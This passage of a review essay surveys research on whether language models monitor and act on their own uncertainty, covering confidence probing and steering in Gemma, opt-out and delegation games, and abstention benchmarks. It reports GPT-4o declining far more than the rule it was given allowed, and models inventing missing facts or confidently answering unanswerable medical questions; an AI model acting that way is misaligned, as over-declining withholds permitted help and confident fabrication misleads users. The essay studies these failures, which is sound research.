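M is the number of options. H is the entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and log M when every option has an equal share. Suppose a model has to choose Australia's capital from four cities and gives Sydney 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is about 0.88, but its accuracy on the question is 0.01. If Canberra had the 97% instead, the consistency would be the same but the accuracy would be 0.97. A model that is reliably wrong therefore has high consistency and low accuracy.

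In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test covered new specialties, confidence followed consistency more closely, with correlations of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model predicted success on many questions that it reliably got wrong. When researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency. Across all the questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

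Yax and colleagues distinguish third-person from first-person metacognition. In the third-person kind, a model can learn from its past results which subjects it does well on, much as a teacher who has marked enough of a pupil's work can predict that he will do well at subtraction and badly at long division. This is useless on an unfamiliar subject. The first-person kind relies on consistency, which is a property of the model's own state and so is available for any question. It emerged earlier in training and carried over to new subjects.

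This is some of the better evidence against the claim that language models have no information about their own uncertainty. The trained models' estimates depended on the state of the particular network, and they worked on subjects the training had never covered. However, the training changed each network so much that it could no longer answer questions, so the network that made the predictions was an altered copy of the one whose answers it predicted. That is not quite the same as a system monitoring itself while it works. Yax and colleagues also tested only small models and simple recall, so larger models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

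Like models' confidence, people's confidence depended on consistency in Koriat's experiments. Yax and colleagues argue that neither people nor models have direct access to the truth, so agreement with their own beliefs may be the best general sign they can have that they are right.

### Forecasts of the world and forecasts of oneself

Forecasting contests show AI systems at their best. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on a separate set of questions from May to August. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

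A high place in such a contest measures calibration only indirectly. If half of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who gives each a 50% chance will be perfectly calibrated but will probably finish near the bottom. Still, nobody does well by being confidently wrong, so the winning systems must have been reasonably well calibrated on these questions. Their probabilities contained information about what would happen, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model expressing uncertainty is only ever repeating a turn of phrase.

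A system can express uncertainty about the world without knowledge of itself, however. A weather service may run a hundred simulations of tomorrow from slightly different starting points and forecast a 70% chance of rain because 70 of them produced rain. The forecast may be well calibrated, but nobody would say the computer was monitoring its own thinking. Similarly, an AI system could estimate a 70% chance that a government will fall by June because governments in that position have usually fallen.

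Asking a system how sure it is doesn't show whether it knows anything about itself or only about the subject of the question. If it gives a government a 70% chance of falling and answers "yes" when asked whether the government will fall, that answer also has a 70% chance of being right. The system can therefore state its confidence correctly using only what it knows about governments.

In the two remaining studies by Cash and colleagues, the systems accurately estimated how many predictions they would get right, but their confidence did little to separate right predictions from wrong ones. ChatGPT estimated that it would correctly predict the winners of 67.1% of American football games and got 66.4% right. Gemini predicted the winners of nine Oscars, and its average estimate and average score were both 6.13 correct. But the AUROC was only 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.58 for Gemini. Like model A,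 they could have estimated their totals from roughly how predictable football and the Oscars are.

Good forecasting may still involve some self-monitoring. A person who lowers her estimate from 90% to 70% because she hasn't seen the latest polls is accounting for a gap in her own knowledge. An AI system might do this too, but we can't tell from the contest results, because its final number would look the same either way.

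A forecast tests self-knowledge more directly when the outcome depends on the forecaster's own abilities, as it did with the 87 conjectures. The model predicted about six times as many successes as it had. This doesn't contradict the contest results, because the systems and subjects were different. There are also many past governments and elections to learn from, but hardly any records of which conjectures a new model can prove, so a model could be good at forecasting political events and still be bad at forecasting its own performance.

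## Where a stated confidence comes from inside the model

When a model outputs "90% sure", it may have estimated how good its answer is, or it may have produced the number because people often write such numbers after a plain statement of fact. Quattrociocchi and colleagues explain "I'm not sure" in the second way, as a linguistic construction with no confidence signal behind it. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to test this claim by looking for a confidence signal in the activations and changing it to see whether the stated confidence changes too.

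### Reading and changing activations

A model computes a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, so a prompt of 200 tokens produces 12,400 lists. Researchers have several ways to find out what a particular list does.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple formula to predict something, such as whether the answer is right, from the activations at one place | The activations there contain the information |
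| Steering | Add a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs | The pattern influences the output |
| Patching | Damage part of the input, then restore the original activations at one place | That place carries enough information to bring back some of the original output |
| Swapping | Replace the activations at one place with those from another question | Whatever those activations represent carries over to the new question |

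A probe alone can mislead, because it may find information that never affects the model's output. Similarly, a doctor can read a patient's iron level from a blood sample, but the patient doesn't use that number to decide anything. Steering, patching and swapping test whether the information affects the output. But almost any change to a network can disturb it, so researchers make the same change at a control position where they expect no effect.

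### Two questions about confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model works out its confidence and what that confidence is based on. The model might start only when someone requests a rating, or it might form an estimate as it answers and store it for later.

There are also two accounts of what the estimate is based on, both from research on human decisions. Suppose again that a model answers "Canberra" with an output probability of 0.80. On a first-order account, the signal that produced the answer also supplies the confidence, so the model should report about 80%. On a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and may give it a confidence above or below 80%.

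*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compares the two processes to recall and recognition. A person who can't recall Australia's capital may guess Sydney, then recognise that the answer is wrong as soon as she has said it. The paper also argues that a purely first-order system could never detect its own errors, because the answer it chose is always the one it rates highest. This is slightly overstated, since a system that gives its best answer a probability of 0.30 could flag that answer as probably wrong, although it would have no basis for choosing another.

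### Experiments on Gemma 3 27B

Gemma first answered thousands of trivia questions. In a separate run, each prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:". Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12, so they contained some information about whether its answers were correct.

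The order of the prompt matters because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the line break after the answer, the network has processed the whole answer but not the request for a rating, so an estimate of confidence at this point can't be a response to the request. The main control position was the token right after the line break.

For the steering experiment, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations from 25 questions with the highest ratings and subtracted the average from 25 with the lowest. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, and none of the answers contained words such as "maybe", so the resulting pattern could not simply mark right answers or reflect hedging in the text. Adding the pattern at the line break raised Gemma's later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. Steering also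 worked at the final colon, just before the rating, where the effect was strongest at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the control position.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and high ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence. The same restoration at the next token brought back none (−1.4%). A full recovery was unlikely because the damaged answer was still affecting every other position.

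These results could also mean that the line break stores the answer itself and that Gemma judges it later. To test this, the researchers swapped the activations at the line break between a question with a low rating and one with a high rating. Gemma's rating moved towards that of the question the activations came from, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings, which controlled for the disturbance caused by swapping, shifted the ratings less. Swaps at the next token did not transfer confidence.

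Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention between particular tokens. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, and counted how often the rating changed.

| Token that loses access | Source it can no longer use | Ratings that changed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon | Question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon | Token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
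| Final colon | Line break | about 21% |
| Line break | Answer | about 20% |

Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed the ratings no more than the control did. The colon evidently relies more on the line break, which takes in information from the answer about six to eight layers earlier. But most ratings stayed the same under every one of these blocks, so this cannot be the only route. In the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could pass through the 100 or more tokens between them. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from using the last token of the answer, about 50% of ratings changed. When they let the line break keep its access, 20% changed.

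Gemma had therefore formed much of its estimate before it reached the request. Whether it does so in ordinary conversation is less certain, because the prompt's opening introduced a question and the model's earlier answer, which may make some kind of assessment more likely.

### More than the output probabilities

To find out what the ratings were based on, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of the output probabilities for each answer, such as their average and their lowest value. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. They also intervened at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, but this didn't change the ratings. Both findings count against a first-order account.

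But the extra information did not make the ratings more accurate. The average output probability had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the ratings' 0.71. So some of what influences a rating must have little to do with whether the answer is right. One candidate is a bias found in people, who tend to grow more confident in an option because they have chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence of the same bias in language models.

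The follow-up tested whether the stored signal also helps Gemma detect its own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 questions and had it judge each one correct or incorrect. They then tried to predict which of the wrong answers Gemma would reject. Output probabilities did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.481, while stated confidence reached 0.737. Activations at the line break, before Gemma was asked for a verdict, were the best predictor, at 0.958.

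That 0.958 measures how well the activations predict Gemma's verdict, and the verdict was often wrong. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its verdicts distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only weakly.

The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping at the line break changed its ratings, but replacing the activations there with an average did not. Information about confidence was spread along the reasoning trace, especially near its end, so the model could apparently get it from there. When Gemma answered multiple-choice questions, swapping produced a trend that was not statistically significant.

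These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's expressions of doubt reflect no internal confidence signal. The evidence comes from open models of at most 27 billion parameters, and mostly from answers a few words long, so it may not apply to a leading model rating its confidence in a ten-page report. The models were also asked for their ratings, whereas the critics' example is a model that prints "I'm not sure" without being asked.

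### Information that doesn't reach the stated number

Many small models give nearly useless confidence ratings. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. If they contain better information about their accuracy, most of it doesn't affect the percentage they give.

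Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found information about how likely an answer is to be correct in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had a model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it would be right. For one version of Qwen 2.5, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions never exceeded 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite.

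Steering Mistral-7B along a direction for stated confidence moved its average confidence on mathematics questions from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models they studied have the information they need to state their confidence honestly but fail to use it.

This result and the Gemma results, where the stated rating did depend on an evaluation of the answer, seem to conflict but could both be true of the same model. Miao and Ungar took their activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, while the signal in Gemma appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate. Directions at right angles are also weaker evidence of separation than they may seem, because activations tend to vary together, so the readings from two such probes can still be correlated.

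In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for what raises a model's stated confidence. They studied wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had given with high stated confidence. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured how the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones changed. They focused on cases where this preference fell sharply, meaning the model had favoured a high rating more for its own wrong answer than for the correct one.

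They traced the difference to a small set of components in the middle and later layers, acting at the last token before the rating. In one model, 3,000 of the 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the bias towards high numbers, depending on the model and the questions. The critics are therefore partly right about such models, because much of a stated "95%" can come from a general bias towards high numbers that has little to do with the particular answer.

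Adjusting ten of these components improved calibration, but not always in a useful way. For Llama 3.2, replacing their activations with a fixed average cut the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and gave every answer 20% confidence would have almost the same Brier score (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16) and no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Steering, a gentler adjustment, left a larger calibration error (0.063) but gave a better Brier score (0.146), so it probably preserved more information about individual answers.

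### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Other research bears more directly on a model that declines to answer when nobody has asked how confident it is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then broke the model's activations down into features, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

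Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The film title "12 Angry Men" activated a feature for known names, while "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated one for unknown names. The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name features were more active on them.

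These features affect not only whether the model answers but also what it says about its knowledge. When asked if it was sure it knew a certain player or song, Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Strengthening the unknown-name feature on familiar names made "yes" less likely, though Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect as slight.

Another feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to passages about things nobody has disclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The prompts did not say which questions the model would get wrong, so the feature must also respond to something about how the model processes the question. This counts against the objection that the model has only learned how people write about the unknown.

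Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. If the question is about something familiar, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and answers suppress these default features, and Claude replies "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the default features stay active and Claude says it has no record of him. When researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess.

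In this case, the words "I cannot find a definitive record" depended on a signal inside the network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names. This is better evidence against the critics' claim than a confidence rating given on request, because nobody had asked Claude how sure it was. But the account is incomplete. The researchers had to push some features far beyond their normal strength to get a result, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

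The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, but Claude could not recall a paper he had written. People make a similar mistake when they assume Sydney is Australia's capital because they know so much about it.

### Errors that look like knowledge

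Models are sometimes wrong even when their internal signals show high certainty. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model always answered correctly when asked directly, then put the same questions in other prompts with the same meaning until it made a mistake. The model must have known the answers, yet it had high internal certainty in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model and setting. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports the same pattern using two measures of certainty, the probability of the answer and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers.

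Methods that reduce errors by detecting uncertainty will miss these confident errors. Simhi and colleagues found that some methods which performed well on average did disproportionately badly on them. A probe trained specifically on confident errors did better than the general methods, but only by 1% to 5%.

One explanation is that the signals depend on how easily the model retrieves something, not on whether it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall. A false association that appeared often in the training data could then produce signals as strong as those for a fact. Reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models made confident errors and then reinforced them while reflecting.

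None of this shows that the models don't monitor themselves, since people who are certain that potatoes come from Ireland have the same problem.

### Whether a stored estimate is metacognition

Gemma's stored estimate fits Nelson and Narens's definition of monitoring fairly well. The network gathers information from the finished answer, forms an assessment that differs from the output probabilities, and later bases its rating partly on that assessment.

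One could object that the network only judges whether an answer fits a question, which involves no knowledge of itself. The follow-up supports the first part of this objection, because Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma could also detect wrong answers it had not produced. Its d′ was 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones from elsewhere, and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. The same ability seems to work on anyone's answers, and Gemma's own mistakes are the hardest for it to detect.

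A model that judges its own answers with the same skills it uses on other people's is still checking its own work. Nelson and Narens don't require a special faculty that works only on oneself, so "monitoring" is a fair word for what Gemma does, as long as it doesn't imply privileged access or a feeling of doubt. "Metacognition" also implies control. If Gemma's confidence estimate influenced only the ratings people requested, it would be monitoring without control, like the powerless spy that Nelson and Narens imagined.

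## Whether models act on their uncertainty

Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that language models can exercise control of this kind. In their view, people can refrain from judging, but a model must always predict. If so, a model's estimate of its own confidence could never stop it from answering.

A model has to produce tokens, but it can do so without asserting an answer. When someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model can start with "I" and continue with "don't know", just as a student can write "I don't know" in an exam without answering the question.

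The critics can reply that a model may print "I don't know" only because people often write it. A recorded message that says "we can't help you with that" whatever the caller asks isn't withholding judgement. To withhold judgement, a model must decline more often when its answer is more likely to be wrong. Researchers can test for this with a method developed for animals.

### The opt-out test

Monkeys can't say how sure they are, so experiments let them choose whether to take a test. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) describes the usual design. An animal can attempt a task and earn a large reward if it succeeds, or decline and receive a smaller reward for certain. If declining earns half as much as succeeding, the animal does best by declining whenever its chance of success is below 50%. If it mostly declines the trials it would have failed, its choices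 contain information about its own performance.

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues gave people and a bottlenosed dolphin a choice of this kind. Both had to sort stimuli into two classes and could skip a trial for an easier one. People mostly skipped the hardest trials, where they could barely tell the classes apart, and the dolphin did nearly the same. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* (Beran, Decker and colleagues, 2012) later used the method with young children, who judged whether a colour was more pink or more blue and could ask for help. They asked most often about colours near the midpoint.

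The standard objection is that the children could have been responding to the colour and not to their own uncertainty. A child who often fails on purple can learn to ask for help with purple, just as she learns to press one button for pink and another for blue. Asking for help would then be her response to a third colour, and she would need no information about herself to use it.

Robert Hampton's 2001 tests of memory in rhesus macaques made this explanation less likely. A monkey saw a picture and had to recognise it after a delay. On some trials it could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises the results, accuracy fell as the delay grew and the monkeys declined tests after long delays, but they stayed accurate after long delays when they could choose whether to take the test. Learning to decline after any long wait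 wouldn't make a monkey more accurate on the long-delay tests it did accept. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* similarly found that monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report a consensus in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that simple learned associations can't fully explain the results from primates. In some experiments, researchers gave rewards and penalties only after several trials, which made it harder for the animals to learn which stimuli to avoid. An animal might also decline a test because no answer attracts it strongly, so researchers had apes and macaques choose whether to take the test before it appeared, or bet on an answer they had already given. The animals could still express confidence and doubt accurately.

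It remains hard to show that an animal *knows* it is uncertain, because it could act on its uncertainty without being aware of it. But control in Nelson and Narens's sense requires only that an estimate of performance change what the animal does. Subias and colleagues also point out that people may use external cues to judge themselves, so an animal that does so might still be monitoring itself.

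### Answering or delegating

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the opt-out test for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. The prompt shows how well the teammate did on earlier questions. The model doesn't have to give a confidence rating, so imitating how people talk about confidence doesn't help.

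Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right and its teammate gets 60%. If the model always delegates, the team scores 60%. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, and the teammate gets 60% of those right, the team scores

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

or 80%. To do better than 60%, the model needs some information about individual questions.

That information might again be a surface cue, like "purple". Models have read a great deal about which subjects people find hard, so a model could delegate every question on quantum chemistry without using any information about its own state. Ackerman therefore adjusted statistically for surface cues such as the topic, the type of answer and the length of the question. For some models, the adjustment also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

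After adjusting for surface cues, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right in an earlier test and to delegate those they had got wrong. The effect was small, with a partial correlation (the correlation that remains after accounting for other factors) of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Decisions were more closely related to the spread of a model's earlier output probabilities, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Squaring these correlations shows that earlier correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation in decisions left unexplained by surface cues, and the spread of probabilities at most about 25%.

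Newer models generally did better, but surface cues often predicted their decisions at least as well as their own uncertainty did. The models also misused some cues. For example, several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some models were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record, and almost all the OpenAI models were biased towards answering. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of the two players, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

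The results may be weak partly because the models' answers weren't stable. When the models chose to answer, they gave a different answer than before nearly 30% of the time, so the earlier test imperfectly predicted what they would have got right during the game. The low correlations therefore probably understate how well the models used whatever signal they had when choosing.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether a model can use knowledge of the answer it would give. The prompt told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could tell what it would have answered should avoid that option. Many models changed their answers more often than when told that the earlier response had been lost, but at best about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models changed their answers in a way that Ackerman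 could not explain by random guessing, added noise or a preference for implausible options. Their scores in the Delegate Game followed a different pattern, so knowing whether one can answer may be a separate skill from knowing what one would answer.

### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

Some of the researchers who traced confidence ratings inside Gemma ran a more direct test of control. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. One question asked who had received a certain engineering award in 2010 and offered three people's names and "Golden Gate".

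In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice and rescaled these probabilities to match that model's accuracy on other questions. The models couldn't yet decline to answer, so a decision to decline can't have affected this measure of confidence.

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option of not answering. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised caution, although every question did have one. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, it is slightly lower than the published accuracy, which doesn't match those shares.

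| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 30% | 13% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 42% | 31% | 27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 14% | 4% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 40% | 16% | 44% | 71% |

A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. This was reasonable, since there was little behaviour to explain, but the results therefore cover only models that decline fairly often and can't show that language models in general do.

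GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would decline to answer in the second. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. The effect was roughly ten times as large as that of any other factor the researchers measured, including how hard the question was, its topic and wording, and how much relevant text Wikipedia had. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 other runs with the options in different orders. GPT-4o was therefore more likely to decline the question where its confidence was lower, even when two questions were equally hard.

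This answers the objection about purple well, but not completely. The researchers summarised each question's topic and wording in ten numbers, which captured only 23% of the variation among the questions, so the summaries may have missed some cues.

The models also gained little by declining, as the table shows. GPT-4o gave about 34 fewer right answers per hundred questions and about 23 fewer wrong ones. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have lost about 36 right answers and avoided about 21 wrong ones. So although its confidence clearly influenced when it declined, GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

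### Changing the confidence and changing the rule

The first two phases showed that confidence and declining are correlated. In the third phase, the researchers tried to change Gemma's confidence directly by steering it, much as in the experiments on its confidence ratings. This time they derived the steering pattern by comparing 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer over declining with 25 where the preference was weak. They applied the pattern in both directions while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

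Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, which suggests that the extra questions were somewhat harder for it.

The effect is large, but the steering pattern may represent more than confidence. Because of how the researchers chose the 50 questions, it could partly represent an instruction to pick or avoid the fifth option. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence from declining towards the real answers. But they calculated that shift partly from the probability of the fifth option, so we would expect it to predict how often Gemma picked that option.

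The fourth phase avoids this problem because it changed only the instructions. Each model was told to estimate its confidence silently, answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise choose the fifth option, which now meant asking a more knowledgeable model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose and less often when its confidence in the first phase had been higher. The two effects were about equally strong (1.03 and 1.09 on a standardised scale), while the effect of question difficulty was 0.05.

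The models did not apply the rule accurately, however. A model that followed it exactly would be equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence equalled the threshold. According to the researchers' fitted equation, GPT-4o reached that point when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. At 60% confidence, this happened at a threshold of about 10%. GPT-4o was therefore much too cautious by the standard it had been given, especially when its confidence was moderate. DeepSeek came much closer to the rule, with a balance point of about 76% when its confidence was 80%.

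In all four models, the ratings they gave when asked also helped predict when they would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the output probabilities. These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The decision to decline therefore seems to draw on more than the output probabilities, but the additional information doesn't necessarily improve it.

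Together, the four phases are strong evidence against the claim that models must always answer. The models declined many questions, and how often they declined depended on their earlier confidence and on the rule in the prompt. But these models answered with a single number and wrote no reasoning trace, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

### Questions that have no answer

A model that reasons at length has more opportunity to notice that a question is unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do notice, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some contain a false premise, ask about something nobody knows, or leave out a necessary fact. In one, a person asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

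A model could pass by refusing to answer, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. Even so, most of the 20 models often gave definite answers. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on the medical question set MediQ. Larger versions of Llama did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Two reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were built from. On average, they were 24% less likely to abstain when they should have, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. In one of them, longer reasoning traces improved accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did.

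Post-training may explain much of this. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of its post-training. Abstention mostly improved as the model was trained on examples and preferences, then got worse after a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. If nearly all the problems in that stage had a correct answer, the training would have done little to teach the model when to abstain.

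The comparison covers only two reasoning models, and the program that judged the replies agreed with human judges 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, but one of their results counts against this. A prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without significantly increasing the share of abstentions that were mistaken. If the models had been unable to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, the prompt should have made them decline both kinds.

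Overconfidence is particularly worrying in medicine, where a confident answer to an incomplete question can harm a patient. In 2025, Maxime Griot and colleagues tested models on MetaMedQA, which includes unanswerable medical questions. They state their conclusion in their title, *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Ackerman cites the same research as evidence that models can sometimes report a lack of knowledge. Both readings can be right, because a model may sometimes report that it doesn't know, but too rarely for a doctor to rely on it.

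The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may do better. Leading models from 2026 usually reported suitable doubt in ConfidenceBench, but they had to state their confidence as a number. A model that can give the right number when asked may still answer a question despite its doubt when nobody asks for that number.

### A usable signal with the wrong threshold

Suppose a model would get six of ten questions right if it answered them all. Its internal confidence is 80% on each right answer and 40% on each wrong one, so its discrimination is perfect. If it declines only when its confidence is below 30%, it will answer all ten questions and make four mistakes. With a threshold of 60%, it would decline the four it would get wrong and answer the other six correctly.

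Watson's model of the opt-out test likewise treats an animal's bias towards one choice and its metacognition as separate traits. Language models seem to differ greatly in bias. In the second phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek declined 82% of the questions, while Llama declined 4% with the same prompt. Scoring rules that reward guessing could lower a model's threshold for answering during training without removing its internal uncertainty.

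The wording of the prompt can also determine whether a model uses its signal. With the original instructions in the fourth phase, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. They used the most effective paraphrase for the main test, so the results show what Gemma can do with suitable instructions, but not what it usually does.

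In reasoning models, a sign of uncertainty may appear partway through a trace and still not affect the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open models mathematics problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The prompt allowed the reply "I don't know". The models gave that reply to between 17% and 54% of the problems. In other cases they made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. One model kept returning to the fact that a problem never defined its operation, but didn't stop.

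The researchers then interrupted the traces and asked for an answer at once. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could correctly decline at some point in the trace. Probes trained on the activations could also distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the trace. The models often correctly explained what was wrong with a problem, but this is weaker evidence, because the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

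The researchers also built a method that monitors such signals in the activations during reasoning and encourages the model to abstain when they suggest that the problem has no answer.

| Model | Declined unanswerable problems, before | After | Accuracy on answerable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
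| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The models declined many more of the unanswerable problems while losing little accuracy on the others. Their activations therefore contained usable information that the models had not been acting on. However, an outside program supplied part of the control, so the improved results reflect the whole system rather than the model alone.

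A better threshold for declining to answer can't prevent the errors that models make with high internal confidence. A model may therefore decline too rarely because it has no internal sign that it is wrong, or because it has one and answers anyway. The text looks the same in both cases. More facts or better internal signals would help with the first, while training that rewards well-judged abstention could help with the second.

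### When an agent should search

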